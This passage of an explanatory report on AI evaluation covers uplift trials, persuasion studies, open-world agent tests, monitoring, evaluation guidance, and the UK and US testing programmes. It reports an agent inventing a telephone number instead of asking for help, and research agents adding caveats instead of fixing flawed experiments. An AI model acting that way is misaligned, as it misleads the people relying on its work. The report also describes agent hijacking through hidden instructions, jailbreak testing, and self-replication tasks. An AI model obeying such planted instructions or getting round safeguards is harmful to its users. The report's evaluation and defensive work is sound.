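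Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a related warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". More runs help only if some of them go unrecognised as tests. In the example, making the tests realistic enough to cut recognition from 90% to 45% would leave 165 informative runs out of 300 and lower the bound to about 1.8%. Reaching the same bound with the original tests would take 1,650 runs.

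## Human trials and observation of real work

A model's effect also depends on the people who use it. A model could answer every question about laboratory work correctly and still be little help to a beginner who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. To measure what people gain from an AI system, researchers have to study the people using it, in randomised trials or in their ordinary work.

### How an uplift trial works

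In a randomised uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to work with an AI system or without it, then compare the results. Randomisation leaves only chance differences in talent and motivation between the groups, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. The group without AI should still have the other help people normally use. Otherwise, researchers would credit the AI with things a search engine could have supplied.

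*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

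The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. The researchers registered the main outcome, completion of a core sequence of three tasks, in advance, so they could not later pick whichever outcome made the AI look most or least useful. In the main analysis, they counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the sequence. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if, for example, struggling participants were more likely to give up in one group than in the other.

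### Four people against five

In the AI group, four participants (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is not evidence that AI made no difference, because the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

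Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

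n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, detecting a doubling takes about 320 people per group, and detecting a 1.4-fold increase takes about 1,600.

When few people finish a task, their partial progress gives more information than the completion rate. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Using a Bayesian model that combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

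This estimate uses more data than the main outcome, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also assumes that results on one task are informative about the others. The evidence favours a modest benefit for these users and models, and makes a very large one unlikely.

The measured benefit was small even though the researchers had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks. Participants who used AI more did not succeed more often on the one task with enough successes to check. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial therefore measured what beginners got from AI after brief training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because users with more practice or better software might achieve more.

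### Persuasion experiments

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can measure a change of opinion within minutes. Every participant also rates their opinion on a scale, so the result does not depend on a few rare successes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat with an AI about a non-political topic, and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person.

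The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, relative to the neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
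| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and had a strong incentive to do well, with prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but it did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

AI lost its lead when the researchers made it write at about the debaters' speed and length. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. Its lead may therefore not extend to spoken debates, where it could not deliver nearly as much information.

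The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the fundraisers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is better established. Whether AI would have the same advantage in raising large donations is unknown.

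The timing of the measurement also matters. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. These later figures are better evidence about lasting opinion change, though a campaign that contacts voters the day before an election might care most about the immediate effect.

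### Productivity in ordinary work

Trials put people in artificial situations for a limited time. Observational studies can follow thousands of people doing their normal jobs, but they usually decide for themselves whether to use AI. Those who do may already be more productive, or may start using it just as they begin a busy project.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have been added to the shared code. The study's data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

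This ratio also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer's output rises by 50% after adoption while these colleagues' output rises by 20%. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, an increase of 25%.

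The main estimate from this design was that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the increase was about 22%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave averages of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain and well short of a doubling.

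A productivity target can also encourage people to raise the count without doing more work, such as by splitting one change into several. That does not seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of pull requests that the company later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is some reassurance about quality, although this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain.

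In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI-assisted work closer to the point where it reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

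| Outcome | Multiple of the level without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The measured increase is 180% when counting commits but 30% when counting finished releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were appearing overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The researchers could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

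They explain the shrinking effect by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with equal weights shows what this means:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by no more than 26%. The gain could be much larger if AI also took over the reviewing, so the present gap between commits and releases may not last.

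The comparison with a year earlier keeps secret AI users out of the control group, but the effects of other changes during that year could be mistaken for effects of AI. Adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, which makes this error less likely but does not rule it out. Demirer and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. The trial tested an earlier generation of tools, so it does not directly contradict the newer results, but it shows why an increase in code is weak evidence that people are saving time.

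### Open-world evaluations

Both studies of developers measured people and AI working together. Researchers can also give an agent a long task in a real setting and examine the run in detail to find out what it can do largely by itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. It usually has only one or a few tasks, and people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers judge the run mainly by reading the logs.

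Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The programming was easy, but the agent also had to handle security certificates, write a privacy policy and complete Apple's forms. It submitted a breathing-exercise app after about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

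The logs contained details that a pass result alone would have hidden. When Apple's form required a telephone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, with only $25 spent on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

This case is good evidence that an agent could publish an app with little help, but it gives almost no information about how often one would succeed. An agent with only a 5% chance of success could still succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. They see the evaluations as early warnings, and they told Apple about this result four weeks before publishing it because agents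 might soon submit spam apps in large numbers.

Some tasks also lack an outside authority like Apple to accept or reject the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the original researchers grade its work. These researchers knew the subject well, and the agent could not find their answers online. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing resources to answer each question and write a paper.

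The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored two out of six and one out of six, both clear rejections. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions the evidence could not support. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both stopped after spending less than half of their model budget. GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different scaffold, produced similar results on one of the questions.

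The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at research. The original authors had spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer, so there is no direct human comparison. The faults in the experiments are still informative, because the agents had time and money left to fix them. These faults also help explain why a long time horizon on software tasks may not carry over to research.

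### Cost, delay and newer models

These studies come closer than automated tests to the outcomes that governments and employers care about, but they take much longer. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, or more than 22,000 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $450,000, compared with about $3,500 per model for the automated hacking tests in the earlier example.

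A long trial may also be out of date before it ends. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result describes a changing mixture of systems. By the time the researchers published it in February 2026, developers had released newer systems. The persuasion researchers had less trouble keeping up because their conversations were short, and they could include more recent models in later experiments.

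Automated tests are therefore the only practical way to examine every new model. Human trials can provide criterion evidence that AI benchmarks usually lack, by checking whether those tests predict anything useful. Because a single trial cannot establish this, researchers would need to repeat it with models of different ability and see whether higher benchmark scores go with greater uplift. They could save money by repeating the trial only after a large rise in scores. Giving some participants an older model would let researchers separate the effect of the new model from differences between the trials.

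### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can keep up with new models more easily because it collects evidence while people use them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring broadly as any measurement of a system after it has at least partly entered service. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops to identify six kinds of monitoring.

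| Kind of monitoring | Main question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users and of good quality? |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? |

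A clean test record cannot rule out rare failures, but monitoring can reveal them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses would happen about ten times a day in a service with a million daily uses, though somebody still has to notice and record it. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles and describe repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring and field studies. They do not recommend a tested method for solving these problems.

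Incident counts can mislead if nobody knows how much people use each system. If users report every failure, a system with fifty reports from a million uses fails much less often than one with ten reports from 10,000. A rise in reports could also mean reporting has become easier. Developers would need to share usage figures, at least in confidence, before a government could compare failure rates.

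Monitoring also lacks a natural comparison group once everyone has access to a system. An organisation can create one by introducing the system in stages and randomly choosing which teams receive it first. If the software company had done this, He and colleagues could have compared developers with and without access in the same month without worrying that the most enthusiastic developers had adopted AI first. An organisation should also decide what to measure before the rollout, and include any added burden on people later in the process, such as the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra work.

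## Official guidance on running and reporting evaluations

Official guidance on AI evaluation, much of it published by governments since January 2026, also begins with deciding what to measure before collecting data. The guidance covers how to run a sound test and how to report it so that others can judge the result.

### The main documents

In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and has three main parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took public comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft rather than a final version.

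The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In February 2026 it published a short list of agreed principles in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its longer July guidance builds on NIST's draft and is for third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer) who use existing automated tests. The July guidance doesn't cover safeguard tests, propensity, expert assessment, human uplift or the special problems of testing agents, although much of its advice applies to agents.

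The July guidance does not cover the interpretation of results either. A tester who followed it would have a good record of how a model got its score, but no advice on whether that score justifies releasing the model. NIST's draft goes further, with a third part on analysis and reporting.

NIST and the Network agree on a great deal, but they did not reach their views independently. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the Network and hosted the December 2025 meeting that produced the preliminary consensus, which reflects many of CAISI's own efforts. Agreement between NIST and the Network is therefore weaker evidence that a practice works than agreement between independent groups would be.

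The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) carries more legal weight, because developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects what the model did rather than a mistake in the method. A result is reproducible if others who follow the same procedure get a similar one.

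In August 2026, NIST released another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The method starts from an organisation's own goals instead of a benchmark. The organisation tests a system through a set of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. For example, a hospital that wants AI to draft discharge letters might need to know how long doctors spend correcting the drafts, which a general medical benchmark would not measure. But two hospitals that design different assessments may be unable to compare their results.

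### What testers should do

The table compares the Network's July guidance with some of the related advice in other documents.

| Practice | The Network's July guidance | Some related advice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| State the construct | Define it precisely in advance and acknowledge what it excludes | February principles and NIST AI 800-2 call for clear objectives; TEVV-Athlon starts from the organisation's objectives |
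| Register the plan in advance | Best practice, but mentioned only in the glossary | February principles: specify the purpose before starting |
| Report uncertainty | Give standard errors or intervals | February principles: include uncertainty estimates |
| Record elicitation | List the settings tried and rejected, and explain the final choice | February principles: describe the elicitation for each evaluation |
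| Keep logs | Save full records of the tested model and any model used as a grader | February principles: make methods repeatable; EU Code: ensure reproducibility |
| Check for cheating | Limit internet access, read transcripts and use automated scanners | February principles: use quality checks such as transcript analysis |
| Independent review | Document the code so that outsiders can review it | EU Code: use outside evaluators, with some exceptions |

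The Network's guidance does not require anyone to check the third-party evaluator's work. An evaluator independent of the developer can still use a faulty grader or choose a convenient analysis. Someone with confidential access to the test items and logs could look for these problems, much as a financial auditor examines a company's private accounts.

### Registering the plan in advance

Testers register a plan by writing down what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see any results. The Network describes a demanding version, where evaluators review and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model. They can then fill in the results without changing the questions to fit what they found.

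Without a plan, a tester can run many comparisons and report only the interesting ones. If a tester compares two equally good models on ten unrelated benchmarks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who sees only the benchmark with that difference will think one model is better. CAISI avoided this problem in its DeepSeek evaluation by committing to all nine benchmarks in advance.

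Testers can plan elicitation even though they cannot know in advance which prompt will work best. They can decide beforehand which items to use for tuning, how much to spend and when to stop. They can also choose the final scoring rule in advance. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so heavily on the rule for counting cheating that a tester who chose the rule after seeing the figures could have reported almost any conclusion.

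A plan that nobody outside the organisation has seen gives readers little assurance. If publishing the plan would reveal test items, the tester can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. After the test, an outside reviewer can receive the plan in confidence, recalculate the code and confirm that the plan has not changed.

Testers should still investigate surprises after registering an evaluation. In the laboratory trial with beginners, the unplanned analysis of partial progress was useful, and readers could treat it more cautiously because they knew it was not the registered outcome.

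### Planning for uncertainty

The Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty and, where possible, to use a power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size.

Take two models with true success rates of 80% and 85% on some kind of question. The formula used earlier for the laboratory trial gives the number of items each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with one trial per item and a different set of items for each model:

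n ≈ 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15)/0.05² ≈ 900

If both models answer the same items and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 450 items are enough to tell the models apart reliably. GPQA-Diamond, with 198 questions, is too short. A tester who set aside three-quarters of the items for tuning prompts would need a benchmark of about 1,800 items to have 450 left for the final score.

Reporting uncertainty would be a change for many researchers, judging by the review of 445 benchmarks. The papers in that review predate the new guidance, so the review cannot show whether the guidance has helped.

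### Recording settings and keeping logs

The Network wants the elicitation record to include the prompt, the reasoning effort, the company hosting the model and whether safeguards were on. Evaluators who tried to defeat the safeguards should also describe their methods and the effects.

Testers should also report the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Some variation remains even at zero, partly because the hosting company processes requests in batches, which can affect the output. A tester therefore cannot assume that a single run at zero gives an exact score.

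Evaluators also need to explain how they combined the results of repeated trials. If a model solves an item in three of five trials, it scores 0.6 on that item by the average and 1 by majority vote. It also scores 1 if a single success is enough, but 0 if every trial has to succeed. "Accuracy over five trials" could refer to any of these scores.

The Network recommends keeping the tested model's full inputs and outputs, along with the reasoning and decisions of any model used as a grader. Evaluators should record the exact version of the tested model and of the evaluation code. They should also label each run as debugging, development or final testing, so that nobody later mistakes a trial run for a result.

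These logs are especially valuable when a developer changes or withdraws a model, because outsiders can no longer rerun the test but can still regrade the saved answers and recheck the calculations. Logs also help when the benchmark itself is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues corrected the τ-Bench scores by examining what agents had done on each task, which they could not have done with a table of averages.

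Benchmarks need version numbers for a similar reason. The Network suggests changing the first number for a major redesign and the later numbers for additions or small fixes. Readers could then tell when two scores came from different versions of a test, such as FrontierMath before and after its corrections.

### Where the Network agrees

The Network's February list has eight areas of agreement, most of which appear in some form in the table. One that is missing from the table is that a report should describe each evaluation separately. When a developer combines several tests into one score, a strong result in mathematics can hide a weak one in security.

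Members also agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, while technical readers should still get the details. A policymaker might only need to know that a model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts and that its safeguards were off. An expert would also want the token budget, the scaffold and the transcripts.

AISI reports agreement that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply with it in Swahili, and a country that relies on tests in English could miss this.

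### What the Network leaves open

The February list also has five open questions. One is whether evaluators should use risk models, which describe how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. For a hacking test, a risk model would identify the likely attackers, what they could already do and which obstacles the AI might remove. Testers would then have a reason to choose one task over another. But some people at the Network's December meeting pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when a tester only wants to compare models on a public benchmark.

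Members have since published their own answers to three of the questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises:

- On priorities, France's evaluation institute recommends first identifying the decision that the work will inform and the results that would change it. Evaluators should start with light tests and go further only if these find something.
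- On sharing information, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods. It would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons or methods for defeating safeguards.
- On testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

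France's advice would save money, but light tests can miss abilities that appear only with a larger budget, as AISI's hacking experiments showed. It is therefore safer to use a light first test as a reason to investigate further than as a reason to stop. The Network's July guidance leaves open whether cheaper evaluations count as good practice and which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

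The Network also did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare and missing information easier to notice, but one designed for multiple-choice tests would be a poor fit for a study of human users. STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in developers' model reports, started with only chemical and biological benchmarks, so its template can cover the details that matter for those benchmarks without having to fit every kind of test.

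### Do detailed rules help?

One objection to detailed rules is that they soon go out of date. A rule written in 2025 might have required testers to use SWE-bench Verified and allow 2.5 million tokens per hacking attempt. By mid-2026, testers following it would have been using a flawed benchmark and a token limit that seriously underestimated the best models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. It wants to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

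Following rules can also turn into box-ticking. A developer could define its construct, register its plan, report its margins of error and save every log, yet use a test with a wrong answer key. NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft discusses a related danger, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Corporate Compliance Insights therefore advises companies to ask whether the evaluation told them what they needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than try to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

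Rules can specify what testers must disclose without specifying how they test. For example, a requirement to report the token budget, and whether the success rate was still rising at the limit, will remain useful after a requirement to use 10 million tokens is outdated. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) takes a similar position on an earlier NIST draft. The company praised NIST for not prescribing methods in a fast-changing field, but wanted test results in widely used documentation formats that both people and software can read.

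This reply is more convincing for reporting than for quality. Disclosure lets experts discover that a test was poor only if they have the time and access to check. It also doesn't prevent harm during the test, so some minimum rules about conduct are still necessary. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work. Both practices would have been relevant to AISI's July incident.

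## What national programmes measure now

Several governments now test frontier models themselves. The table compares the largest programmes.

| Programme | What it tests | Access to models | What it publishes | Who can act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and effects on society | Before and after release, by agreement with developers | Broad trends and some results for named models | Developers, policymakers and security agencies |
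| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | General ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards | Voluntary agreements, or downloads of open models | Detailed reports on Chinese models | Developers and federal agencies |
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking ability | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Its benchmark is classified | The NSA's director, who decides which models the scheme covers |
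| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act, and risks across the EU | The Commission can demand it | The Act prescribes no fixed set of figures | The Commission, which can order changes and impose fines |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its findings with developers, who can use them to strengthen safeguards, and with security bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Companies decide how to release their own models, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that sharing these findings helps them do so.

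The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
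| Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |
| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%, a lead of 23 percentage points. The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of steps such as buying computing power, and models did worst on the later steps. A 60% success rate on these tasks therefore does not mean that a model could copy itself across the internet 60% of the time.

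AISI also measured uplift among people without a scientific background who were asked to write a virology protocol. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would imply a success rate of about 54% with AI. The effect is much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found in their laboratory trial, though that trial tested carrying out laboratory work rather than writing a protocol.

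For safeguards, AISI reports how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In one test of protection against biological misuse, this took 10 minutes. In a test of a different system six months later, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have shown this improvement.

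Expert time is a useful measure because it approximates the effort an attack would take. But the time depends on who the experts are and what they already know. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, whereas the seven-hour one required a new method, and once someone publishes a method, the next attacker may need only minutes. AISI also warns that a model may comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer.

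More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI found that models' GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Measuring capability alone would therefore give a programme little information about how easily people could misuse a model.

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and says that the Trends Report is not meant to compare particular models. Readers can see the direction of progress but cannot repeat the tests. AISI has published more detail elsewhere, for example about its simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

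### CAISI and the assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but much of its work on American models remains private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company.

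CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order in late September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the two terms have the same official definition, so the new name does not indicate any change in what models can do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is responsible for unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

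CAISI's most detailed public reports this year are about Chinese models. In July, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that the company Z.ai had released three weeks earlier. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the installation. On the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

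For agent tasks such as PortBench, CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens. The weighted total is all output tokens, plus 23% of distinct input tokens, plus 2% of all input tokens, including text the model rereads. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read one million distinct tokens, with 20 million input tokens in total, would use 830,000 weighted tokens. The limit is therefore less strict than it looks next to AISI's budgets of 50 million or 100 million ordinary tokens.

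The table shows percentage scores and standard errors from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). ExploitBench uses 41 faults in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the software.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
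| PortBench (held out) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On the held-out PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The two models were level on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test on which all three models are near the top. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the held-out test separated the models much more clearly than the public one did.

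The report also covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent will read. For each model, CAISI used one set of scenarios to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured how well that attack worked on another set. None of the 31 attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models.

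CAISI tests safeguards in a more standardised way than AISI. It uses a fixed set of requests and public jailbreaks, and scores both whether the model complies and how much relevant detail it gives. The fixed set makes models easier to compare, but may miss weaknesses that an expert would find. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. A test with only the first kind of request would have made the model look much safer. In any case, people who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

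### Months behind and dollars per task

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI independently found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 performed similarly on AISI's narrow hacking tasks.

For models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI counts the months since the release of an earlier American model with similar estimated ability. It also fits trend lines to the models that set a record for their country. For DeepSeek, it did this using 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

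The margin of error on a model's ability adds little uncertainty to the estimate of how many months it trails the American frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 about eight months after GPT-5's release. The American frontier rose by roughly 57 points a month, so DeepSeek's margin of ±28 points equals about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, since DeepSeek's own selection implied a gap of two months instead of eight. Release dates can also distort the estimate, because a company may hold back a finished model for commercial or safety reasons.

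A less capable model may still be attractive if it is cheap. To compare costs, CAISI looked for an American model that was neither significantly weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the full set.

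The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. These are the prices per million tokens that CAISI used.

| Type of token | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the system has already stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

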